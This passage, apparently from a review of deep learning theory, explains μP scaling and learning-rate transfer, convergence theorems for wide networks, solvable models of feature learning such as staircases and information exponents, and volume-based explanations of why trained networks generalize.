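Greg Yang and Edward Hu solved this problem by choosing a different scaling for each type of layer. They looked for rules that keep activations from vanishing or exploding as the width n grows, while letting every layer's activations change noticeably at each step. The result is the maximal-update parameterization, or μP. The table compares it with the standard parameterization for SGD, using Chen and colleagues' version of the rules. Each cell gives the variance of the initial weights, then the step size.

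| Layer | Standard | Maximal-update |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1; η/n | 1; ηn |
| Hidden | 1/n; η/n | 1/n; η |
| Output | 1/n; η/n | 1/n²; η/n |

Under these rules, the hidden weights start with variance 1/n, so each has a size of about 1/√n, and a sum of n random terms of that size is about 1. Because the output weights are only about 1/n, the gradient for each hidden weight is also about 1/n, and a step changes the weight by about η/n, which is much smaller than the weight itself. But the changes line up with the incoming activations, so n of them together change each activation in the next layer by about η, whatever the width.

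Adam needs a different rule because it rescales each gradient before the step. A hidden weight changes by about η however small its gradient, and n aligned changes add up to nη. The step size for hidden layers therefore has to fall as 1/n. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives this form.

### Convergence results of 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues proved a counterpart to Chizat and Bach's theorem for deep networks under μP. In an infinitely wide network of any fixed depth, training changes the features, but the features of different training examples remain linearly independent at every step. The output weights can then stop changing only when every error signal is zero, by the full-rank argument from the theorems on the loss surface. So if training converges, it converges to a global minimum.

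Chen and colleagues prove that, in the infinite-width limit, training cannot reach in finite time any of the exceptional points where the features lose their independence. A finite-width network might still approach one. The proof uses the fresh Gaussian randomness that each layer's starting weights contribute whenever the features below them change. It assumes a smooth activation function, such as tanh or SiLU, and excludes certain coincidences among the inputs, such as two being perpendicular.

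They also tested the claim in networks with three hidden layers and widths from 8 to 4,096. As the width grew, the features changed less and less under the standard parameterization. Under a deep version of the mean-field scaling, they changed but became nearly dependent, while under μP they changed and stayed diverse. The networks had to fit only ten CIFAR-10 images, which is a small test of independence. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, and features can be independent yet so similar that training takes extremely long.

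*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* proves that, for finite-width networks including transformers, gradient descent with suitable step sizes comes close to a stationary point from almost every starting point. The proof uses a PL constant that depends on the current parameters and is positive almost everywhere, rather than one constant for a whole region. The permitted step size depends on the depth and on the network's narrow layers, while in kernel proofs it depends on the largest width. The theorem does not guarantee fast progress, because the PL constant can shrink towards zero along a path even if it stays positive.

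Tsipory and colleagues kept the kernel argument but removed the requirement that the parameters stay near their starting point. They added constant Gaussian noise to gradient flow, along with weight decay just strong enough that, without any data, the parameters would keep their random starting distribution for ever. Their central inequality, modelled on the second law of thermodynamics, limits how much more likely training can make any event. Let β now be the inverse temperature, so that a larger β means less noise. With a suitable choice of a free constant, the inequality implies that an event with probability p at the start has, at every later time, a probability of at most

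C·p^(1/(β+1))

where C depends on the starting loss. The event to avoid is that the smallest eigenvalue of K becomes too small. In a wide network this is exponentially unlikely at the start. The root weakens that guarantee, and extra width in proportion to β restores it.

Under the standard parameterization, the theorem requires a width of about n² for one hidden layer and n³ for more than one, up to logarithmic factors. The expected loss then falls exponentially to a floor proportional to n/β or n²/β. Lowering this floor requires less noise, and therefore more width, but does not slow the exponential decay. In the paper's experiments with one hidden layer, the gradients of the outputs changed direction substantially during training, so training was not lazy.

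Noise helps this proof, whereas it was an obstacle in most earlier kernel proofs. But this noise has the same strength in every direction and at all times, unlike the sampling noise of SGD. Tsipory and colleagues could not extend the proof to μP. They suspect this is because their method preserves favourable properties of the starting weights, while feature learning has to create properties the starting weights lack.

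They also explain why the noise cannot be much stronger. An earlier theorem shows that if β grows more slowly than n, the training and population losses end up close together. A network trained with that much noise therefore cannot fit random labels, because it would then also predict new random labels, which is impossible. A convergence theorem for stronger noise would have to assume something about the labels.

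### Carrying the step size from small models to large ones

The main practical prediction of the feature-learning limit is that engineers could find the best step size on a small model and use it on a large one. If training approaches a limit as networks get wider, the best step size should also approach a limiting value.

Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training transformers of different widths on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The best step size fell as the models became wider under the standard parameterization, but stayed almost the same under μP. They then tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the pretraining.

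In one simple case, the reason for transfer is exact. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) notes that for a linear network with one hidden layer and a single training example, the equations under μP do not contain the width at all. Take f(x) = (1/n) Σₖ aₖbₖx, with input and target both 1 and step size ηn. Let s be the average of aₖbₖ, which is also the output, let q be the average of aₖ² + bₖ², and let r = s − 1 be the error. One step of gradient descent gives

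s′ = s − ηrq + η²r²s

q′ = q(1 + η²r²) − 4ηrs

These two numbers determine the loss throughout training. The two-parameter network is the case n = 1, and any wider network that starts with the same s and q has exactly the same losses. With random starting weights, s and q differ between widths only by about 1/√n.

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) was the first to prove that the best step size converges to a nonzero constant as the width grows, but only for deep linear networks. For realistic networks the evidence is mostly experimental, and *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer* describes a proof for general networks as an open question.

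Even a general proof of convergence would not fully explain why transfer works, because engineers need the best step size to settle at the modest widths of their small models. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) calls transfer fast if, as width grows, the extra loss from using a small model's settings vanishes faster than the gap between the small model's loss and the limiting loss. The existence of a limit does not imply this. Simon and colleagues point to evidence that a few spectral properties, including the sharpness, settle quickly under μP and largely determine the best settings. It is less clear why they settle so quickly in realistic networks.

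Developers usually train larger models for longer, and width-dependent corrections that are negligible at each step can accumulate over a long run. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) treats this as a major challenge for the theory. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites findings that transfer works mainly early in training, and that engineers have to adjust weight decay to make it last.

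### Finite networks as approximations of infinite ones

The study of infinite limits reflects a broader belief, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations of infinitely large ones. They compare this to solving a fluid-flow equation on a grid of points. A finer grid takes more computation but comes closer to the true solution, just as a larger network should come closer to the ideal, infinitely large one.

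The hypothesis implies that finite size saves time and money but usually makes the result worse. Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis would be refuted if someone found a general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide. Nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it.

One difficulty is that theorists can take a network's size to infinity in many ways. In a residual network, where each layer adds its output to a running total, they can scale each addition by 1/depth or by 1/√depth. The two choices give different infinitely deep networks, and lead transformers to learn qualitatively different solutions. The order in which the data and the parameters go to infinity can matter too. With infinitely many parameters and a fixed dataset, a network can fit every example, so its training loss does not follow the scaling laws by which larger language models gradually improve. To describe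 those models, theorists probably have to let the data and the parameters grow together.

If the hypothesis holds for the right limit, a convergence proof for that limit would also help explain the low loss of ordinary networks. The proof would need to give a convergence rate that depends on the data, since no network of practical size quickly learns a parity of many random bits. The kernel theorems give a rate but don't include feature learning, while the theorems of Chizat and Bach and of Chen and colleagues allow features to change but give no rate.

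## Solvable models in which networks learn features

Theorists can get a convergence rate for a network whose features change during training if they give up generality. They simplify the network and the data until they can calculate the whole training path, then check whether realistic networks behave the same way. Simon and colleagues compare such models to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and which gives them intuition about more complicated systems.

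### Linear networks learn one component at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, calculated the training path of a linear network with one hidden layer. They assumed whitened inputs, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Under squared loss, the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs then contains everything the network can learn. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into independent components, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern with strength s.

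Suppose the starting weights line up with these components, so that the components do not interfere with each other. Let a and b be the weights that carry one component through the two layers. Gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab)

This is the two-parameter network again, with target s instead of 1. The network's own version of the component has strength u = ab, which changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u). If the two layers are balanced, meaning that a = b at the start, they stay equal and a² + b² = 2u. Therefore

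du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The same equation describes a population that grows exponentially until it runs short of food. While u is small, it grows as e^(2st), and it levels off as it approaches s. Starting from u₀, it reaches half its final size at

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s)

For u₀ = 0.001, a component of strength 4 reaches that point at about t = 1.04, and one of strength 1 at about t = 3.45. The table shows a network learning both components, with half the sum of squared errors as the loss.

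| Time | Component of strength 4 | Component of strength 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3.45 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The loss hardly changes at first, falls steeply around t = 1, levels off just below 0.5 and then falls again. The first plateau occurs near a saddle at the origin, where all the weights are zero, and the second near a saddle where the network has learned the strong component but not the weak one. Theorists call this pattern saddle-to-saddle learning.

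Smaller starting weights make the pattern clearer because they lengthen the plateaus without changing how long the drops last. If u₀ is 10⁻⁶, the half-way times increase to 1.90 and 6.91, but the components still take 0.55 and 2.20 time units to rise from 10% to 90% of their final sizes.

The formula also helps explain why the loss becomes low quickly. Making the starting weights smaller adds only a logarithmic delay, and the network first learns the components that matter most to the loss. A third component of strength 0.1 would take until about t = 23 to be half learned, but leaving it out would add only 0.005 to the loss. If the network has fewer hidden units than there are components, it ends training with the strongest ones learned, which gives the lowest loss possible at that width.

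### How far the linear formula holds

In practice, starting weights are random and do not line up with the data, so Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations that started from small random weights. The data had 32 orthogonal inputs, each with 1,000 output features generated by a branching tree. The formula was a reasonable approximation for both a linear network and one with tanh units, which squash their inputs to between −1 and 1. They warned that the agreement for the nonlinear network was "likely to be problem dependent".

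They also found starting weights for which extra depth delays training by only a limited amount. If each layer starts as a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths, a signal can pass through any number of layers without shrinking. By contrast, a product of many random Gaussian matrices shrinks most directions and stretches a few.

The plateaus depend on small starting weights. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that smaller starting weights, more depth, stronger batch noise and weight decay make networks learn more strictly one component at a time. A linear network also can't show how SGD finds a nonlinear pattern, so theorists need other models.

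### Searching for one direction

In the simplest nonlinear model of this kind, the target depends on a single hidden direction. Each input x is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, and its label is y = g(θ·x), where θ is an unknown unit vector. The learner is given g and adjusts a unit vector w to match θ. The overlap m = w·θ measures its progress and equals 1 when the two vectors agree.

In high dimensions, a random w starts almost perpendicular to θ. The squares of its d components add up to 1, so its component along θ is typically about d^(−1/2) in size. For d = 1,000, that is about 0.03.

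How much this matters depends on g. Any reasonable g is a weighted sum of the Hermite polynomials 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated with each other when z is Gaussian. If cⱼ is the suitably scaled weight on the polynomial of degree j, the population loss under squared error is

2 Σⱼ cⱼ²(1 − mʲ)

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) defined the information exponent k as the lowest power of m that appears in this loss. Near m = 0, the slope of the loss is proportional to m^(k−1), so it is substantial from the start when k = 1. When k = 3, the slope is proportional to m², which starts at about 0.001 for d = 1,000.

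The targets z³ and z³ − 3z have different exponents. The average of z·z³ is 3, so z³ has a linear trend and k = 1. In z³ − 3z, the second term cancels that trend, so k = 3. ReLU and sigmoid functions have k = 1. Learning z², which has k = 2, is known as phase retrieval because the measurements lose the sign of the signal.

Online SGD uses a fresh example at every step. Each example contributes a signal of about m^(k−1) towards θ, along with noise of about 1 in the same direction. Over T steps, the signal grows in proportion to T and the noise in proportion to √T, so the signal exceeds the noise once √T exceeds 1/m^(k−1). From a random start, this takes about d^(k−1) examples. For k = 1 this estimate is too low, because noise in the other d − 1 directions also turns w away from θ, and averaging it out takes on the order of d examples.

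Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these counts are correct up to constants and logarithmic factors:

- For k = 1, online SGD needs on the order of d examples.
- For k = 2, it needs on the order of d, multiplied by one or two factors of log d.
- For k of 3 or more, it needs about d^(k−1).

With 1,000 dimensions, SGD needs thousands of examples for z³ but about a million for z³ − 3z. The theorem assumes a positive starting overlap. For odd k, a run that starts with a negative overlap moves towards zero and slows down there.

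SGD spends nearly all of this time finding the direction. Once the overlap reaches a fixed value, such as 0.5, SGD needs only on the order of d more examples, whatever the exponent. The loss therefore stays on a long plateau and then drops, as it did for sparse parities.

The model also shows what a network gains by learning features. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) reports that a kernel method, or a network in the lazy regime, needs about d^q examples to learn a polynomial of degree q in d dimensions. For z³ in 1,000 dimensions, that is about a billion examples. A fixed kernel needs so many because it cannot concentrate on the one direction the polynomial depends on.

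### Staircases

A target with several hidden directions may be a staircase, in which each part that a network learns makes the next one easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied this for targets that depend on a few coordinates out of d. They compared two functions of four bits, each +1 or −1:

- the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
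- the single product z₁z₂z₃z₄, which is a parity

The staircase and the product depend on the same four bits, but online SGD needs on the order of d steps to learn the staircase and about d³ to learn the product. To learn the product, the network has to find all four bits at once, from a signal of only about d^(−3/2).

The *leap* L of a target measures how many bits the network has to find at once in the hardest step. It is the largest number of new bits that any term adds when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the product. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that online SGD on an ordinary fully connected network needs about d^(L−1) steps when L is at least 2, and about d steps when L is 1, except in rare cases where the terms have special coefficients.

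A more complicated target can therefore be much easier to learn. A product of six bits has a leap of 6. Adding a second term, the product of three of those bits, lowers the leap to 3. For d = 1,000, this reduces the estimated number of steps from 10¹⁵ to 10⁶.

Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 hidden units on d = 100 input bits, with a target whose four terms were products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The test error fell in stages. The network learned the single bit in roughly d steps, the next two terms in about d³ steps each and the last in about d⁴. For each term after the first, the exponent is one less than the number of bits the term adds. By this rule, the product of 14 bits alone would need about d¹³, or 10²⁶, steps.

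The theorem behind the conjecture is narrower, covering only two-layer networks trained one layer at a time with modified gradient steps, Gaussian inputs and a restricted class of targets. The proof shows saddle-to-saddle learning only when the leaps get larger as training goes on. Even so, one can calculate the leap before training and use it to predict which runs will fail. A random parity of 30 bits, for example, has a leap of about 15.

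### Using the same examples twice

All these counts assume that SGD uses each example only once. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) found in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that repeating a batch even once can change them drastically. In 5,000 dimensions, they trained a single ReLU unit on a target proportional to z³ − 3z. After two steps on the same 15,000 examples, the unit's weights clearly overlapped with the hidden direction. With a fresh batch at each step, the unit learned nothing in two steps. Online SGD is estimated to need d² examples, or 25 million here.

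Lee and colleagues explain the mechanism with a single unit σ(w·x) that starts at w = 0 and takes two steps on one example (x, y). Ignoring the part of the gradient that does not involve the label, the first step gives

w = ησ′(0)y x

The unit's input on the same example is now w·x = ησ′(0)‖x‖²y, which contains the label. The second step therefore adds

ηyσ′(ησ′(0)‖x‖²y)x

This is the update SGD would make if the label were a nonlinear function of y instead of y itself. On a fresh example, w·x would not depend on that example's label in this way.

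Transforming a label can make it correlate with a direction it was previously uncorrelated with. If y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is zero, but the average of y³·z is 324. Cubing the label therefore lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1, and for a suitable σ the second step contains a y³ term.

The *generative exponent* is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. It is at most 2 for every polynomial. Lee and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn any polynomial of a single hidden direction θ from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, if SGD reuses its batches. This number is close to the minimum for any method, since θ has d unknown components. The result disproves a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reuse could lower the number of examples only to about d^(L/2).

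The proof requires training the layers separately and choosing the activation functions to suit it. But Lee and colleagues also trained an ordinary network of 1,024 ReLU units on z³ − 3z. Gradient descent on one fixed batch reached a low test error with roughly d examples, while online SGD did not find the direction even when given on the order of d² examples.

These results contradict the usual advice that fresh data is better. They don't show that repetition helps language models in the same way, because the proofs rely on Gaussian inputs and on reusing a batch immediately, whereas a model trained for a second epoch sees an example again only after many others.

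### A threshold for hard directions

Some directions remain hard to learn even when batches are reused. If the target is even, as z² is, then every function of the label is also even, so none correlates with z. Dandi and colleagues proved that for such targets, no fixed number of steps on a batch of size of order d can learn the direction as d grows.

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) studied what happens after those early steps. They trained two-layer networks by full-batch gradient descent on n examples in d dimensions and let n and d grow in a fixed ratio. The network first learns the easy directions, for which the gradient is large, and arrives near a saddle. To leave the saddle, it needs a direction of negative curvature that points towards the hard directions.

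Whether the Hessian has an eigenvector that overlaps with the hard directions depends on n/d, the number of examples per dimension. The Hessian is an average over examples, so random variation among them produces a band of eigenvalues. When n/d is small, this band is wide and hides the useful direction. Above a threshold value of n/d, a separate negative eigenvalue appears below the band, and its eigenvector overlaps with the hard directions.

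For phase retrieval with a single GeLU unit (a smooth relative of ReLU), the calculated threshold is about 6.0 examples per dimension. In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs per setting, success rates rose near this threshold. Gradient descent from a random start therefore needs about twelve times as much data as the best known efficient method, which needs only 0.5 examples per dimension. Starting the unit in a direction that a separate algorithm had estimated from the data reduced the number of examples needed about fivefold.

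The threshold also explains one case of grokking, where a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. With 5,000 dimensions and 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its starting value. Later the unit turned towards the hidden direction and the gap between the two losses closed. Closer to the threshold, the negative eigenvalue is harder to separate from the band, so the delay is longer.

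This quantitative prediction of success and failure was close. But the theorem covers only the Hessian after a fixed number of steps. Montanari and Wang present its link to what gradient descent does later, over a time that grows as log d, as a hypothesis supported by simulations.

### From many sudden drops to a smooth curve

The loss of a language model usually falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, which seems hard to reconcile with plateaus and drops. One possible explanation is that a large model learns a great many features, each suddenly but at a different time.

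Suppose feature p has strength 1/p, and a network learns it suddenly at a time proportional to p. By time t, the network has learned a number of features proportional to t. If each missing feature adds the square of its strength to the loss, then after the network learns the first P features, the loss is 1/(P+1)² + 1/(P+2)² + …, which is about 1/P. The loss therefore falls as 1/t, without visible steps. If the network has room for only m features, its loss levels off at about 1/m.

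*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that online SGD can produce a power-law fall in loss. A two-layer network, with both layers trained at once, learns a target that is the sum of many units with perpendicular weight vectors. If the strength of the target's pth unit falls as p^(−β), with β above ½, the loss falls as t^(−(2β−1)/β) until the network's width limits it. A feature no longer contributes to the error once it is learned, so the network's remaining units can learn others. The width needs to exceed the number of features only by a logarithmic factor.

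Their proof requires an even activation function with an information exponent above 2, which helps keep the features from interfering. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) treats quadratic units, where the exponent is exactly 2 and the features interact throughout training. The output of such a network depends on its weight matrix W only through WWᵀ, much as a linear network's output depends on the product of its layers. If the weights start aligned with the features, each feature again follows du/dt = 2u(s − u), up to constants. If the weights start random, the network still recovers the features in order of strength, each at a time proportional to 1/s. The loss follows the same power law when the strengths fall fast enough.

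Simon and colleagues place *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) in the same line of research and cite work by Bordelon and colleagues on how nonlinear feature learning can improve scaling laws. These models show that sudden learning is compatible with smooth loss curves. But they assume the feature strengths that determine the loss curve's exponent, so they do not explain why the strengths in natural data would follow a power law.

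### What carries over to real networks

The most general prediction is that training moves from simple patterns to complex ones. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 images sorted into two groups of classes. It compared a convolutional network during training with shallower ones, which served as simpler functions, and measured how much of the network's information about the labels the simpler functions also contained. The paper conjectures that a simple function accounts for nearly all of this information early in training, and that the network later goes beyond that function while keeping what it had learned. It reports that the results support the conjecture, and that the network kept the simpler functions even while overfitting.

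This agrees with the solvable models, but a network with a fixed kernel also learns in order, because its errors shrink fastest along directions with large eigenvalues. With a fixed kernel, each error starts shrinking at once, and halving it takes the same time whatever the starting weights. In the feature-learning models, smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau before each error shrinks. The order in which a network learns is therefore weaker evidence for feature learning than how its plateaus change with the starting weights. The number of layers is also only a rough measure of complexity, and the experimenters say the right measure is unclear.

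Some of the mathematics of linear networks extends to ReLU networks, because a ReLU network acts as a linear network on any set of inputs that activate the same units. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses linear networks as modules to analyse how ReLU networks learn features. Theorists have also solved simplified models of attention, associative memory and networks that learn modular addition. Simon and colleagues say that each model captures only part of nonlinear learning and that "no unified framework has emerged".

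The numerical predictions are harder to transfer to real networks. In most of these models the inputs are pure noise, spread equally over all d directions, which is why a random start is nearly perpendicular to the target. Images and text vary much more in some directions than in others. The search could take far fewer than d^(k−1) steps if the important features lie in the directions with more variation, and more steps if they lie elsewhere. The models' features are also usually perpendicular to one another, and the nonlinear models have at most two trained layers.

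For the artificial targets, the models explain why SGD reaches a low loss in a reasonable time. Each stage of learning has a detectable signal, and completing it strengthens the signal for the next. To apply this explanation to a language model, researchers would need something like the leap of natural text. Calculating a leap requires a list of the target's terms, which nobody has for text or images.

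## Explanations from the volume of low-loss solutions

Unlike the solvable models, which follow training step by step, volume arguments compare only how much of parameter space different solutions fill. If parameter settings that compute simple functions take up nearly all of the low-loss region, then almost any method that reaches a low loss should end at a simple function, and the details of SGD should matter little. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed a version of this claim as the volume hypothesis. An earlier form appeared in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, which compared 13 ways of training the same image classifier, two of them without gradients. All 13 produced classifiers that generalized far better than a linear model.

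### How the volume shrinks as the loss falls

Suppose two parameters a and b each lie between −1 and 1. The loss a² + b² has a single minimum, at the origin, and is below ε inside a circle of area πε. For ε = 0.0001, the circle covers about 0.008% of the square. The loss a²b² is zero along both axes and below ε wherever |ab| is below √ε, a cross-shaped region that covers a fraction √ε(1 + ln(1/√ε)) of the square. For the same ε, this region covers about 5.6% of the square, or about 700 times as much as the circle.

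The difference grows as ε falls. Dividing ε by 100 divides the circle's share by 100 but the cross's share by only about seven. For a wide class of losses whose lowest value is zero, the volume with loss below a small ε is approximately

V(ε) ≈ Cε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m adds a slowly varying correction. For a² + b², λ is 1 and m is 1, while for a²b², λ is ½ and m is 2. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, note that λ is half the number of parameters if the Hessian at the minimum has full rank. Directions in which the loss stays flat, or rises more slowly than a quadratic, make λ smaller.

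The network f(x) = abx shows how this can favour simple functions. With a single input of 1, its loss is ½(ab)² if the target is 0 and ½(ab − 1)² if the target is 1. If a and b each range from −2 to 2, the loss is below 0.0001 on about 2.3% of the square for target 0, but only 0.5% for target 1. Parameters drawn uniformly from this square are therefore about five times as likely to come this close to f(x) = 0 as to f(x) = x.

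### The learning coefficient as a measure of complexity

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses λ to analyse Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over parameters, the prior, and reweights it according to how well each parameter setting predicts the data. It multiplies the prior density at each setting by e^(−nL), where L is the average negative log-probability that the setting gives to the right outputs on n examples, then rescales the result to get the posterior.

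Near a solution with loss L₀, only settings within about 1/n of L₀ keep a substantial weight. Their volume is about n^(−λ), so the total weight of the region is roughly e^(−nL₀)n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives a score, where lower is better:

nL₀ + λ ln n

The learner therefore trades accuracy against complexity. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10, while a more complicated one has λ = 50 and a loss 0.01 lower. The learner favors the simple solution until 0.01n exceeds 40 ln n, at about 43,000 examples. Watanabe also proved that, if the model can represent the true rule, the expected excess loss of Bayesian predictions on new data is about λ/n.

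In a large network, λ can be far below half the number of parameters. For this reason, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, claims that "overparametrized" models are not really overparametrized. Researchers also estimate λ around trained networks to help interpret them. But the theory describes Bayesian learning, so experiments are needed to test whether SGD ends in the same regions of parameter space.

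### How often SGD finds each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, stopping each run when it classified all of them correctly, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. They counted two runs as finding the same function if all 100 answers matched. There are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers.

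They then estimated how often random weights that fit the training images would give each set of answers. Drawing such weights directly would have taken far too long, so they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which describes an infinitely wide network with random weights.

The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample, and their frequencies typically agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks, for a recurrent network that classified film reviews, and for variants of SGD such as Adam.

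This is good evidence that SGD and Bayesian sampling favour the same functions on easy tasks, though it is less striking than the figure of 10³⁰ suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's frequency mostly follows from how often each image is misclassified. Much of the agreement therefore arises because both methods tend to misclassify the same images. The Gaussian process also cannot learn features, so the comparison is most informative for tasks that do not require learning them.

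### Drawing networks at random

Chiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis without a Gaussian process. In a method they called Guess and Check, they drew every weight of a small convolutional network uniformly between −1 and 1, and kept the network only if it classified all the training images correctly. This was feasible because the training set contained 2 to 32 images from two classes. The network had over 10,000 parameters, enough to fit those images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. Yet the networks that passed did about as well on new images as SGD-trained networks with a similar loss.

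The comparison included only networks with similar losses. It used normalized weights because multiplying a ReLU network's weights by a constant can lower the loss without changing any classification. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that SGD does much better without the restriction to similar losses, because most of the randomly drawn networks have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the agreement to poor starting weights. Starting weights between −1 and 1 produce very large outputs, so once the network classifies the training images correctly, the gradients become tiny and SGD practically stops. They trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. From these starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, against 82.8% for random drawing. With a standard initialization, SGD averaged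 96.3%, while random drawing's accuracy stayed about the same.

They also started SGD from randomly drawn networks that already fitted the training images, and this improved test accuracy in almost every case. Making the networks wider improved SGD's results but hardly changed those of random drawing. Making them deeper worsened the results of random drawing, while SGD's results worsened or stayed the same. On these small problems, SGD reached better solutions than typical networks that fit the training data.

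The architecture still matters. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the result of Chiang and colleagues also holds with squared loss, but disappears when the network is replaced with a model designed to have no preference for simple functions.

### Larger training sets

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) measured volumes for training sets of up to 600 images in ten classes. The weights in their networks could only be +1 or −1, so volume meant the number of weight settings. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time. Each visit to a combination of training and test accuracy adds a penalty that makes the walk less likely to accept a move there again. The penalties needed to make the walk visit all combinations equally often show how many settings produce each combination.

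The table gives test accuracy for their basic network on handwritten digits. The second column shows the most common accuracy among all settings that fit the training images.

| Training images | Typical random solution | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the dataset grows, so that volume matters more with more data. The accuracy gap does shrink in percentage points, but such gaps tend to shrink whenever both methods approach 100%. In relative error rates, the typical random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. The results are therefore weak evidence that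 the difference would vanish on large datasets.

In *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), Entao Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular physics to estimate volumes in networks with continuous weights. They report that, at a low training loss, the solutions filling the most volume generally did better on new data than those SGD reached. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one example it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

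This finding supports the volume hypothesis's claim that the architecture favours good solutions, if the largest regions generalize best. But it undermines the claim that volume alone determines where SGD ends, if SGD reaches solutions that generalize worse. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* proposes that gradient-based training gets trapped in solutions that do not generalize, much as a liquid that cools too fast fails to crystallize. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks learned modular arithmetic and then memorized new, noisy data. Those sampled by volume kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, fell to about 75%.

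### Theorems about typical solutions

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, in which the model is a product of matrices, with or without nonlinear functions between them. It proves that solutions found by random drawing generalize worse as the matrices get wider and better as more matrices are multiplied. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, however, such solutions generalized worse with extra depth but not with extra width, so the effects depend on the model and the task.

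In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a more general positive result for a ReLU network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from all bounded settings that fit n training examples to within a small tolerance. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs.

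This is because a large network can contain the small one in an enormous number of ways. In each layer, only the w units that reproduce the small network need particular incoming weights, about W each. The other units can have almost any incoming weights, as long as their outputs don't affect those w units. For W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, this constrains about 100,000 of the roughly 10 million weights. A similar argument works when some training labels are wrong. But Madhow and Wang point out that such a learner "cannot be feasibly implemented".

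### Why volume does not explain speed

Volume may help explain which low-loss solution SGD finds, but it does not explain how SGD finds one in a reasonable number of steps. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn network computes the target function. Pakman and colleagues explain that drawing networks until one fits the examples may take about 1/p draws, while the number of examples needed to generalize grows only as ln(1/p). If p is 10⁻³⁰, about 10,000 examples are enough to keep the error below 1% with high confidence, but fitting them could take 10³⁰ draws.

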